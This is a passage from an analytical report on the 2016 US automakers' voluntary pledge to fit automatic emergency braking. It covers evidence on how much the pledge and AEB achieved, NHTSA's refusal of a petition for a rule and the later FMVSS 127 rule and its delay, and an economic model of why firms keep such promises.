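The fixed date is the explanation with the best evidence. Four companies that had been well short of the target for years each rose by about 25 percentage points in the year the target applied. But a deadline can't explain why some companies finished early, such as Toyota, which reached 90 percent by 2018, four years before the deadline.

The effect of naming companies is harder to judge. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), Consumer Reports accused General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover of "letting their customers down". Two years later Mitsubishi had gone from 5 to 92 percent, but General Motors had gone only from 29 to 58, and it met the commitment in the last year allowed. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, so criticism may take a while to affect production,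 and some of these improvements were surely planned already.

Naming the companies did at least attract press coverage. Shepardson (2017), in the Reuters story *Some U.S. automakers go slow on automatic emergency braking systems*, used the first results to report on the companies that were behind, and Kelley Blue Book's *Some automakers slipping on promise to make crash tech standard* listed the four furthest behind in 2021. Shepardson also wrote that 19 percent of new vehicles had AEB. That appears to be Consumer Reports' share of models with AEB as standard, since the companies' own reports came to about 30 percent of vehicles. Having one official number for each company made comparison easy and this kind of mix-up less damaging, but it also hid the results for General Motors' heavier vehicles in a company-wide average.

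Because the docket was public, people could notice a missing report as well as a poor one. The docket also gave NHTSA evidence it could act on. A company that filed a low number gave its critics, and potentially its regulator, an argument for a rule. When NHTSA refused the petition for a rule, it wrote in the Federal Register (2017) that it was "continuously monitoring" the companies' efforts and might still regulate. Consumer Reports warned in 2019 that if the slower companies did not catch up, this would "signal the need for mandatory standards".

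The brokers could easily have fixed two of the weaknesses by asking every company to report through the target year and to give a separate share for heavier vehicles. The companies were already counting their vehicles, so neither change would have added much work, though they would have risked having to report an embarrassing number. Independent checks would have cost more, because someone would have had to buy cars, test them and compare the factory counts with other records.

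## What the pledge achieved, and what would have happened without it

The carmakers' reports show how many cars had automatic braking. Estimating how many crashes the pledge prevented also requires knowing what share of crashes automatic braking prevents and how many cars would have lacked it without the pledge. Researchers have measured the effect of automatic braking on crashes quite precisely, but the pledge's effect on the number of equipped cars is much less certain.

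### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

The largest American studies of AEB come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which NHTSA and a group of carmakers set up in 2018 to pool their data. The partnership's January 2025 report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. It found 7.7 million of the vehicles in the crash data.

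Nobody knows how far each car had driven, or in what traffic, so the study used quasi-induced exposure, which substitutes a different kind of crash for mileage. How often a car is hit from behind depends on how much time it spends in traffic, and hardly on whether it can brake for the vehicle ahead. Cars without AEB hit the vehicle in front 467,649 times and were hit from behind 618,350 times, or 76 front hits for every 100 from behind. For cars with AEB, the counts were 115,248 and 364,432, or 32 for every 100.

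That is a drop of 58 percent, but cars with AEB also tend to be newer and may have different drivers. The analysts adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit, the type of vehicle and other factors, and corrected further for models from 2020 onwards, because so few of them lack AEB. The adjusted drop in front-to-rear crashes is 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 50. The method would overstate the benefit if automatic braking caused other drivers to hit cars with AEB from behind more often.

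Newer AEB systems work better, preventing 52 percent of these crashes on models from 2021 to 2023, compared with 46 percent on models from 2015 to 2017. AEB was less effective in the dark, on wet roads and in full-size pickups, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. Models that failed NHTSA's own braking tests also did worse than average. In one of those tests, the car approaches a slower vehicle at 45 mph, a situation the pledge did not cover. The 49 percent is therefore the effect of AEB as carmakers built it, and a system that only just met the pledge would probably prevent fewer crashes.

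In November, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to look at injuries. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes with a moderate or worse injury by 55.3 percent, and those with a serious or fatal injury by 41.8 percent. Both figures include crashes that still happened but hurt people less. It is unclear why the benefit is smaller for the worst crashes. High speed is the obvious suspect, yet the January study found AEB somewhat less effective on roads with lower speed limits. (The November summary gives the improvement over time as 44 to 53 percent, but its results section has 45.5 to 51.6, in line with January.)

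Pedestrian AEB has achieved much less so far. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9 percent, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent. The reduction appeared to be 26 percent in the raw counts, before the analysts adjusted for other differences. The November study estimated the reduction at 8.5 percent and had too few crashes to show whether the system works better or worse in the most serious ones.

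Carmakers, the subject of these studies, also help to choose and design them, and each has one vote on a board that acts only by consensus, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. A carmaker could therefore block a study it disliked. The US Department of Transportation pays for the work, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and runs the analysis. PARTS publishes only pooled results, so the public cannot see which carmakers' systems prevent the fewest crashes.

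Evidence from insurers still supports the main finding. IIHS research also found that systems with both a warning and automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by half. Before the pledge, HLDI found that cars with automatic braking produced 14 to 35 percent fewer claims for injuries to other people. Those claims include many kinds of crash that automatic braking does not address, so the reduction should be smaller.

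### What the estimates of prevented crashes assume

IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries compared with a federal rule. NHTSA had estimated that the pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could, and IIHS estimated how many crashes the extra AEB would prevent during those years. Rear-end crashes injured 547,000 people in 2012, according to Fortune (2016). The pledge was therefore expected to prevent less than 1 percent of such injuries over the three years, mainly because most cars on the road would still be old ones.

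The estimate depends heavily on the length of the lead, which Fortune reported as two years instead of three. If the pledge puts the same number of extra AEB cars on the road each year, the crashes they prevent grow with the square of the time, because the extra cars accumulate. A two-year lead would then prevent 44 percent ((2/3)²) as many crashes as a three-year lead, or about 12,000 instead of 28,000. However, the estimate counts only crashes prevented before the rule would have caught up, and cars fitted early go on preventing crashes for many years after that.

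By 2023 IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. It explained that the figure relied on its finding that AEB halves rear-end crashes, but it did not state the baseline. The higher number might come from a more effective system, a faster rollout or a different comparison. Any such estimate has the same basic form:

*crashes prevented = extra AEB cars on the road × rear-end crashes each would otherwise cause × 0.5*

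The 0.5 is well supported, but the number of extra cars is less certain because it depends on what carmakers would have done without the pledge. The 2016 estimate is based on the assumption that they would have waited for a rule and that NHTSA would have written one. The pledge prevented fewer crashes than IIHS estimated if carmakers would have fitted AEB anyway, and more if they would have waited and the rule had taken longer than NHTSA expected. Both estimates are also forecasts, not counts of what happened.

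### What carmakers were already doing

None of the PARTS, IIHS or HLDI publications isolates the effect of the pledge on adoption. Doing so would be hard because nearly the whole industry signed, leaving no group of carmakers to compare with the signatories. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) calls the pledge "instrumental" in the quick rise of AEB but does not test the claim.

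AEB was still rare when the carmakers signed, but it was spreading fast. Among the nine companies in the PARTS data, it was on 4 percent of 2015 models, 9 percent of 2016 models and 25 percent of 2017 models. PARTS's earlier *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2021), which included Nissan but not Ford or Hyundai, shows a steeper rise, from 5 to 14 to 36 percent. Carmakers plan their models far ahead, so they must have made many of the decisions behind the 2017 figures before March 2016, and some before the first ten companies announced their intention in September 2015.

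Other evidence also shows that automatic braking was spreading before the pledge. In August 2015, IIHS (2015) counted 212 of 784 models offering it, more than twice as many as in 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *More new vehicles get effective forward-crash prevention systems* (2015) reported that Toyota was already planning to sell safety packages on nearly every Toyota and Lexus by the end of 2016, for $300 to $500 on a Toyota. But most carmakers were offering automatic braking as an extra. For the 2016 model year it was standard on only 7 percent of model lines and optional on another 38.5 percent, according to HLDI's *Predicted availability and fitment of safety features on registered vehicles* (2017). Fast early growth doesn't show whether a feature will eventually reach nearly all cars or only two thirds of them.

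Comparing HLDI's forecasts from before and after the pledge doesn't show what would have happened without it, because the forecasts measure different things. In September 2015, HLDI predicted that front crash prevention would not be available on 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2045, and that a federal mandate in 2016 would bring the date forward by only six years. That forecast included systems that only warn the driver, and it counted every car for which a system was offered, whether or not the buyer had paid for it. Later bulletins estimate how many cars actually have AEB.

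The forecasts were also far off in the short run. In 2017 HLDI took the pledge into account and still expected only about 5 percent of registered vehicles to have AEB in 2021. The actual figure was 18 percent. A model that underestimated adoption more than threefold with the pledge included is weak evidence of what adoption would have been without it. HLDI wrote in 2022 that the expected growth "may be due" to the pledge, and in 2024 that the increase "can be attributed" to it, but it didn't test the link in either bulletin.

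### Features nobody had promised

Similar features that the pledge did not cover are a better guide. The table uses PARTS data to show the share of new vehicles with each feature, by model year. The 2023 figures cover only vehicles built by the end of July.

| Feature (% of vehicles) | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB (in the pledge) | 4 | 25 | 56 | 80 | 94 |
| Pedestrian AEB | 1 | 19 | 49 | 73 | 92 |
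| Lane departure warning | 13 | 33 | 62 | 79 | 93 |
| Automatic high beams | 8 | 28 | 53 | 75 | 90 |
| Lane keeping assistance | 1 | 25 | 50 | 69 | 86 |
| Blind spot warning | 25 | 38 | 55 | 66 | 73 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 22 | 46 | 60 | 68 |

Lane keeping assistance, which nudges the steering when a car drifts out of its lane, rose from 1 to 86 percent without a pledge of its own, but the AEB pledge may have helped to spread it. Lane keeping often uses the same forward-facing camera as AEB, so once a carmaker had put the camera in every car to meet the pledge, adding lane keeping or automatic high beams cost little more. The rise of these features may therefore overstate how far AEB would have spread without the pledge.

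Blind spot warning is a better comparison because it usually has its own sensors at the rear corners. It was on six times as many 2015 cars as AEB, but by 2023 it was 21 percentage points behind AEB. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, reached only 68 percent even though it shares forward sensors with AEB. This may be because carmakers could charge for the convenience.

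These comparisons give a rough range for the pledge's effect. In the 2023 model year, the nine companies built about 6.7 million vehicles with AEB. They would have built about 100,000 fewer of these if AEB had spread only as far as lane departure warning, 550,000 fewer if it had matched lane keeping, and 1.5 million fewer if it had matched blind spot warning. The last figure probably overstates the effect, because IIHS and NHTSA were also using their ratings to push AEB.

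The pledge may have had a larger effect on whether AEB was standard equipment, which is what the carmakers had promised. HLDI found that AEB was standard on 78 percent of 2023 model lines, compared with 65 percent for lane departure warning and 52 percent for blind spot monitoring. Making AEB standard meant that buyers of cheap cars got it even if they would not have paid for a safety package.

### Ratings, insurance and cheaper sensors

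NHTSA has credited its own ratings with much the same rise that PARTS attributes to the pledge. Four months before the carmakers signed, NHTSA decided in *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2015) to recommend cars with AEB to buyers. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) called its checkmarks a proven tool because the share of vehicles with crash imminent braking good enough to earn one had risen from under 5 percent to over 80 percent in the 2023 model year.

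The checkmarks alone can't have caused this. NCAP had recommended forward collision warning and lane departure warning since the 2011 model year, yet four years later each was on only about 13 percent of new vehicles. Both then spread quickly alongside AEB. The ratings hadn't changed for those two features, so something else must have caused the increase, such as the price of sensors or the decision to build AEB into most cars.

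NCAP also cannot explain the spread of pedestrian AEB. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian AEB to the ratings for 2026 models, along with a tougher AEB test and several lane and blind spot features. In September 2025, it postponed the change to 2027 models after the Alliance for Automotive Innovation had asked for more time. More than nine in ten new vehicles had pedestrian AEB long before the postponement.

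IIHS's awards are a stronger candidate. To win its top award in 2015, a car already needed the "advanced" front crash prevention rating, the same level of braking that the pledge adopted a year later. IIHS began to rate pedestrian AEB in 2019 and added a night-time test to its top award criteria in 2023. Among models with AEB, the PARTS figures show that the share that could also brake for pedestrians rose from 78 percent in model year 2018 to 98 percent in 2023. The tests may well have contributed to that rise, although most of these models had pedestrian detection before IIHS rated it. The harder test for braking behind other vehicles came in 2024, too late to influence whether carmakers fitted AEB to their lighter vehicles, so it could only lead them to fit better versions.

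An award does not ensure that every car has AEB, because a carmaker can earn one with an optional system and advertise the award while selling most of its cars without the system. This is consistent with 2016, when AEB was widely available but seldom standard.

Insurers save money when cars crash less, and they promoted AEB mostly through IIHS's test programme. It is harder to show that lower premiums persuaded many buyers or carmakers. Falling prices are a more convincing direct cause of AEB's spread. HLDI noted in 2015 that prices had dropped as sensors evolved from radar alone to cameras, lasers and combinations of these, which brought the systems to ordinary cars. Honda had offered a camera-based system on the Accord since 2013, and HLDI expected competitors to follow with comparable cars. Japan and the European Union also began to require AEB on new models in the early 2020s, so carmakers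 that sold there had to develop it with or without the pledge.

### What the early and late companies suggest

These pressures applied to the whole industry, but companies responded at very different speeds. Ten met the target years early. Toyota, the largest early mover, had announced its plans before the pledge existed. The pledge probably changed little for such companies, and ratings, competition and falling costs explain most of what they did. The pledge may still have encouraged them to make automatic braking standard rather than optional on their cheapest models, knowing that their rivals would have to do the same.

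The late companies are better evidence that the pledge mattered. General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover could buy the same cheaper sensors and faced the same IIHS tests, yet each left at least a quarter of its vehicles without qualifying AEB until the target year. No new rating or price drop explains why they all switched at about the same time. In late 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write an AEB rule, which may have added some pressure, but the rule had no compliance date yet.

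Even here, the pledge may only have sped up adoption that was coming anyway. General Motors had been raising the share of its vehicles with AEB by 10 to 20 percentage points a year, and might have reached 95 percent a year or two later without a deadline. Getting there sooner would still be a real gain. If the company built about 2.8 million light vehicles in the target year, as it had in 2017, the 25-point jump that year put AEB on roughly 700,000 more vehicles than if the share had stayed at the previous year's level.

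Stellantis needed its heavier pickups and vans to reach its final target, and had fitted AEB to all of them by the last deadline. General Motors did not need them, because its company-wide average was already high enough, and in 2023 it was still building almost all of its own without AEB. Heavy pickups often go to commercial buyers, who may pay less attention to safety awards, so the pledge is not the only possible reason General Motors treated them differently from its lighter vehicles.

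## The binding rule on automatic braking, and why it took longer

Consumer advocates asked NHTSA for a binding rule on AEB two months before the carmakers signed the pledge. The agency did not propose one for light vehicles until June 2023, and no carmaker has to comply before September 2029. NHTSA spent some of that time writing a demanding standard, but much of the rest passed because it had decided that the pledge made a rule unnecessary.

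### The petition and the refusal

The petitioners were Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook of Public Citizen. They wanted NHTSA to require all three AEB functions in every light vehicle, and to test them at the speeds it already used or planned to use in NCAP and its own research. They argued that the agency had already done the groundwork. It had studied AEB for years, and in October 2015 it had agreed to start work on an AEB rule for heavy trucks.

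By law NHTSA had 120 days to decide on the petition, but it missed the deadline of 12 May 2016. The advocates sent a reminder on 23 May and sued on 23 November, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2016). They asked a federal court in Washington to order the agency to grant or deny the petition within 30 days. NHTSA denied it in a decision dated 18 January 2017, two days before a new president took office.

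NHTSA gave eight reasons, several of which overlap. The best known is that the pledge would make AEB standard sooner than a rule could. Another was that, given the pledge and the ratings, the agency saw no evidence of a market failure "with respect to the offering of AEB technologies". A presidential order on rulemaking tells agencies to identify a market failure before they regulate.

This was a weak argument. Automakers can offer a feature without fitting it to every car, and for the 2016 model year fewer than half of model lines offered AEB at all. A buyer who declines AEB also puts other people at risk, including the driver in front and anyone crossing the road, who have no say in the purchase. Economists treat that kind of harm to outsiders as a standard market failure. For the same reason, NHTSA expressed doubts in 2024 about relying on ratings to spread pedestrian AEB.

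The agency also said it had more urgent rules to write, and named two. One would have required new cars to exchange radio messages about their positions, but NHTSA withdrew that proposal in 2023. The other was the AEB rule for heavy trucks. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reported that it was still a proposal in July 2026, when the government's regulatory agenda listed a revised version as the next step. Refusing the petition may have freed some staff time, but neither rule has taken effect.

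Finally, NHTSA left room for a later rule and denied the petition "without prejudice", so anyone could ask again. But it did not name a date or a level of progress that would make it reconsider.

### Congress orders a rule

In November 2021, Congress passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for forward collision warning and AEB and to require both on all new passenger vehicles. The act let the department choose the compliance date. Similar provisions had appeared in bills in 2020 and earlier in 2021, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). When the act passed, twelve of the twenty carmakers had already reached the pledge's target and the others still had almost two years, so a broken pledge can't have been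 the reason for the order.

NHTSA proposed the rule on 13 June 2023 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023) and received more than 1,000 comments. It published the final rule, FMVSS 127, on 9 May 2024, keeping most of the proposal but giving carmakers more time. The proposal would have given them three years to meet most of the requirements and four to meet those concerning pedestrians in the dark. The final rule set a single deadline of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA said the technology needed longer to mature and reach every model. IIHS (2024) welcomed the rule, which included the night-time pedestrian tests it had asked for, but called the long lead time unnecessary.

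NHTSA had also changed its mind about voluntary measures. In 2017 it expected the pledge and the ratings to bring roughly the same benefits as a rule, but in 2024 it wrote that voluntary measures are meant "to supplement rather than substitute for" its standards. Its main evidence was that around 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of AEB, but only about 65 percent of that model year could pass NCAP's existing braking tests, which are much easier than those in FMVSS 127.

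### What the rule requires

| | Braking pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 95 percent of a company's output, after exclusions | Every new light vehicle up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one test, or 5 mph in both, at 12 and 25 mph | No contact from up to 50 mph if the driver does not brake, and up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too lightly |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact, in daylight and in the dark |
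| Speeds at which AEB must work | Test speeds only | 6 to 90 mph for vehicles, 6 to 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Braking for no reason | No test | Two tests |
| Faults and blocked sensors | No requirement | The car must detect them and warn the driver |
| Switch that only turns AEB off | Allowed | Banned, with an exception for law enforcement |
| If a company falls short | Bad publicity | Recall and fines |

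Press reports often give only the 62 mph figure, which comes from tests where a robot presses the brake pedal too lightly and the car has to supply the rest of the force. The pledge left out this function, called dynamic brake support. When nobody touches the pedal, the highest test speed is 50 mph.

A separate obligation applies between 6 and 90 mph. The car must apply its brakes whenever a crash with a vehicle is imminent, even at speeds that NHTSA does not test, though at those speeds it need not avoid the crash. Carmakers asked the agency to define "imminent", but it declined, saying the word has its ordinary meaning. That leaves them some legal uncertainty about the part of the rule that covers the fastest crashes.

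NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, and another 4,069 pedestrians died after being hit by the front of a light vehicle. The rule would prevent about 6 percent of such deaths. The share is small partly because most new cars would have had some AEB without the rule, so the estimate includes only the benefit of improving on those systems.

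The cost also looks small. NHTSA estimated that 95 percent of vehicles would need only better software, while the other 5 percent would need a radar as a second sensor. The estimated total is $354 million a year, or about $24 for each of roughly 15 million new vehicles. Carmakers objected that the agency had left out some of their costs, but even a total ten times as high would be less than the benefits, which NHTSA valued at $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion. The economic case for the rule is therefore fairly secure, provided that cars can do what it requires.

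### Can cars avoid every collision?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and Glickenhaus, a small sports-car maker, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. They objected mainly to the requirement that a car never touch the test vehicle or the dummy pedestrian. They wanted the agency to accept contact at up to 6.2 mph, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024, but it clarified the rules for warning lights and sounds and fixed a pedestrian test that was harder than intended for very narrow cars (NHTSA, 2024).

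Allowing some failed runs would make the test much easier to pass. Suppose a car avoids the target nine times in ten, and each run is independent. It would pass seven runs in a row only 48 percent of the time, but if five successes out of seven were enough, it would pass 97 percent of the time. The rule sets no limit on how many runs NHTSA may do, so a carmaker that wants to be safe from a recall needs a system that almost never fails.

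Both sides relied on the same track tests. The Alliance pointed out that no vehicle met every requirement in NHTSA's 2020 research. In the 2023 research, one vehicle avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test. The Alliance concluded that this one vehicle's results did not show that the whole industry could pass every time.

NHTSA drew the opposite conclusion from that car. It cost less than the average new vehicle, and its maker had not designed it to meet the rule, so NHTSA reasoned that the technology could not be very expensive or exotic. The agency also cited IIHS tests in which cars approached a stopped vehicle at 43.5 mph. The share that avoided a collision on every run rose from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models. Finally, NHTSA argued that the Safety Act lets it write standards that force carmakers to develop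 new technology, so it can issue a standard that no existing car fully meets.

The legal point is strong, but it does not settle whether 2029 was a realistic date. The IIHS result shows that carmakers can improve quickly once someone tests them at a higher speed, but not how long they need to eliminate the last few failures, at 50 mph or on a dark road, which are likely to be the hardest.

The Alliance objected that the cars in NHTSA's 2023 tests proved little about feasibility because manufacturers had designed them only to meet the 2016 pledge. If so, the pledge's low standard had made a demanding rule harder to defend, since seven years later few cars on the market could show what was possible.

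### The risk of braking for nothing

Braking early enough to avoid every collision makes false braking more likely, and the problem grows with speed. A car travelling at speed *v* with a steady braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in *v*/2*a* seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before it would hit a stopped vehicle. With hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, this minimum is 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.4 seconds at 50 mph.

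In 1.4 seconds, the driver may steer around the car in front, or that car may turn off the road. At 25 mph the software can wait until most such possibilities have passed, but at 50 mph it must decide whether to brake while they could still happen.

Small errors in timing also matter more at higher speeds. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles, at speeds up to 25 mph, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If the variation is the same at 50 mph, a car that starts to brake 0.15 seconds too late travels an extra 3.4 metres before braking and, on the same assumptions, hits the target at about 16 mph. To be sure of avoiding contact, the manufacturer has to make the car brake earlier still. NHTSA replied that manufacturers control variation between cars of the same model and already allow for it when meeting every other standard.

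FMVSS 127 tests for unnecessary braking in only two situations. The car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked vehicles, without braking sharply. Real roads contain far more things that can confuse a sensor, such as overpasses, bends and exhaust fumes, so a system could pass both tests and still annoy or endanger its owner. Drivers also can't switch AEB off with a dedicated button, although a manufacturer may disable it automatically in certain modes, such as when the car is towing a trailer. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called the November 2024 response "a disastrous decision" that would endlessly frustrate drivers.

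Nobody has published a good count of how often this happens. In November 2026, two and a half years after issuing the rule, NHTSA was still asking the public for data on false activations and the danger of unexpected braking. The industry's concern is reasonable in principle, but neither side has shown how many crashes false braking would cause at the higher speeds. Without that figure, we can't tell how many of the 362 lives saved would be offset by those crashes.

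### From the courthouse to 2031

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) contains no arguments, which would normally come in later briefs. Those briefs have not been needed so far. Three days after the filing, the new administration told agencies to freeze and review recent regulations. NHTSA postponed its November 2024 corrections until 20 March, but the freeze did not change the 2029 deadline.

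In February 2025 the department asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed four days later. The law firm Sidley reported that by that spring NHTSA's regulatory agenda included a plan to give carmakers two more years to comply. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was drafting the proposal. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) said carmakers could then be sure only that the uncertainty would continue, because both the case and the rewriting of the rule were unfinished.

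NHTSA published the proposal on 24 November 2026. It would move the deadline to 1 September 2031 for large carmakers and 1 September 2032 for small ones, and clarify how the agency sets test speeds and checks that a car can detect its own faults. It would not lower the required braking performance. The agency is accepting comments for 60 days, so 2029 remains the legal deadline for now.

The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the reason was that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests on 2025 models had found that cars still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA released no pass rates with the announcement, so it is hard to tell how close the cars came to meeting the standard. The tested models were also on sale four years before the deadline, when manufacturers had little reason to meet the standard, particularly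 once the government had indicated that the date would probably move.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The group argued that the 2024 rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply, about three of which remained, and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The second argument is weak, because a system that works at 25 mph may not be able to stop a car from 50. The group's better point was that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which have to brake for every hazard without a driver's help. However, a driverless taxi can carry far more expensive sensors than a family car.

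NHTSA's figures give a rough upper limit on the harm the delay could cause. Once every car on the road complies, the lives saved in one year equal the lives that one year's new cars save over their lifetimes. Selling two years' worth of cars at the old standard would lead to about 720 more deaths and 49,000 more injuries over the decades people drive those cars. The actual harm would be smaller, since many models will meet the rule early when their makers redesign them.

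### Rules that arrived faster

The American rule on electronic stability control, the anti-skid system, took much less time, six years from Congress's order to full coverage. In August 2005 Congress ordered a rule on rollover crashes, with the final text due by April 2009. NHTSA proposed a stability control standard in September 2006 and finished it in April 2007, two years early. Carmakers had to fit the system to 55 percent of their vehicles in the year from September 2008, 75 percent the next year, 95 percent the year after, and all of them from September 2011.

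NHTSA had an easier job with stability control than with AEB. The technology was mature, and the agency wrote a test that most existing systems could already pass. The rule mainly required carmakers to fit a good system to more cars, and the braking pledge also spread a good system to more cars. Because the stability control rule set yearly percentages, a slow company would break the law early on. Under the pledge, Fiat Chrysler only looked slow in the reports for four years. FMVSS 127, the AEB rule, has no yearly percentages.

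Other countries also made AEB compulsory sooner, but with weaker requirements. UN Regulation 152, in force since January 2020, sets a common test for cars and small vans that the European Union and Japan both use. A car must avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 25 mph. At 37 mph, the top of the test range, it may still hit the vehicle at 22 mph. The regulation also covers pedestrians, lets a car repeat a failed run within limits, and allows an off switch as long as AEB comes back on the next time the car starts. Its speed and pedestrian requirements are stricter than the pledge but much more lenient than FMVSS 127, and it gives carmakers some of what the Alliance asked NHTSA for and didn't get.

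The EU's General Safety Regulation of November 2019 required AEB that brakes for other vehicles on new models from July 2022 and on every new car from July 2024. It required AEB that brakes for pedestrians and cyclists on new models from July 2024 and on every new car from July 2026. Japan required AEB on new domestic models from November 2021 and extended the requirement in December 2025 to domestic models already on sale, with later dates for imports and some very small trucks.

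| Measure | Final text | In force for all or nearly all new cars | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stability control rule | April 2007 | September 2011 | 4 years 5 months |
| EU, AEB for vehicles | November 2019 | July 2024 | 4 years 7 months |
| EU, AEB for pedestrians and cyclists | November 2019 | July 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Japan, domestic cars | January 2020 | December 2025 | 5 years 10 months |
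| FMVSS 127, current deadline | May 2024 | September 2029 | 5 years 4 months |
| FMVSS 127, proposed deadline | May 2024 | September 2031 | 7 years 4 months |
| Braking pledge, lighter vehicles | March 2016 | August 2023 | 7 years 5 months |

Carmakers took at least as long to carry out the pledge as any of these rules gives them. The pledge's final text was ready sooner, because the brokers needed about six months of talks, borrowed an existing test and had no duty to publish a proposal or answer comments. The share of cars with AEB was also much lower in 2016 than the share European or Japanese regulators faced four years later, which accounts for some of the pledge's long lead time.

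### Was the pledge three years faster?

When the carmakers signed in March 2016, IIHS said NHTSA thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a rule, three years after the pledge's 2022 target. NHTSA repeated the estimate when it denied the petition. In its 2020 progress report, NHTSA estimated simply that the pledge could make AEB standard three years faster, and its deputy administrator credited the voluntary approach with "significantly faster deployment" than regulation would have brought. The agency had not started a rule by then, so it had no rule to compare the pledge with.

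NHTSA refused to begin a rule in 2017 partly because of the carmakers' pledge. The carmakers finished with lighter vehicles in August 2023, and the rule will apply in 2029 or 2031. This gap of six to eight years is not a fair measure of how much faster the pledge was, because it includes the years that NHTSA's refusal added.

A fairer test is to assume that NHTSA had granted the petition in January 2017 and then worked at a pace it has achieved or predicted elsewhere.

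| Pace | AEB required on all new cars |
|---|---|
| Stability control, six years from order to full effect | Early 2023 |
| FMVSS 127, 30 months to a final rule and then its five-year lead time | September 2024 |
| NHTSA's general estimate in 2017, six to ten years | 2023 to 2027 |
| AEB for heavy trucks, no final rule more than ten years after NHTSA agreed to write one | Unknown |

A rule made at the pace of the stability control rule would have arrived at about the same time as the pledge, and one made at the pace of FMVSS 127 would have arrived about a year after the end of the pledge's target year. A three-year lag is possible but towards the high end, unless the rule had stalled altogether.

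An automatic braking rule might well have stalled, since Congress had not ordered it as it had the two faster rules. In January 2017 the new administration told agencies to identify two regulations for repeal for every new one they issued, and the heavy-truck rule, which NHTSA had already agreed to write, made little progress in the following years. The pledge probably brought basic AEB to all new cars sooner than any rule NHTSA was likely to finish, though the three-year figure was only an estimate.

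NHTSA could, however, have accepted the pledge and started work on a stronger standard at the same time, since nothing in the carmakers' letters prevented it. That standard could not have been as strict as FMVSS 127, because no car met all of that rule's requirements even in 2020. But it could have made NCAP's braking tests compulsory, as the petitioners wanted. In 2022 roughly a quarter of new vehicles had AEB that met the pledge by the carmakers' own count but could not pass those tests, and the standard would have required manufacturers to improve those systems.

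## Why competing firms keep or break a shared promise

All twenty carmakers kept the braking pledge if heavier and lighter vehicles are counted together, although no authority could have fined them for breaking it. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to explain why firms keep such promises, mostly in the context of pollution. Their usual explanation is that a voluntary measure either brings a firm benefits, such as customers or a better reputation, or helps it avoid a rule that would cost it more.

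### What one firm gains by joining

Suppose a kept promise removes the threat of a rule, and take a single firm deciding whether to join. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise and *b* the firm's private benefit, such as extra sales or a safety award. Let *R* be what the rule would cost the firm, and *p* the probability of the rule if there is no promise. Joining costs the firm *c* − *b*. Staying out costs it *p* × *R* on average. The firm therefore joins when

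*c* − *b* < *p* × *R*

In an invented example, keeping the promise costs a firm $100 per car but brings it $60 in private benefit, so joining costs a net $40. A binding rule would cost it $250 per car. If the firm puts the chance of a rule at 30 percent, it expects to lose $75 by staying out, which is more than $40, so it joins. At 10 percent it expects to lose only $25, so it stays out. The break-even probability is 16 percent.

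A firm whose private benefit from keeping a promise exceeds the cost needs no threat to keep it. Toyota was probably close to that position, since it had planned to sell AEB on nearly all its cars before the pledge existed. Such a firm's promise is reliable but changes little, because the firm would have acted anyway. A reluctant firm's promise changes more, but it is also the most likely to be broken if the threat fades.

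### How much a threat can buy

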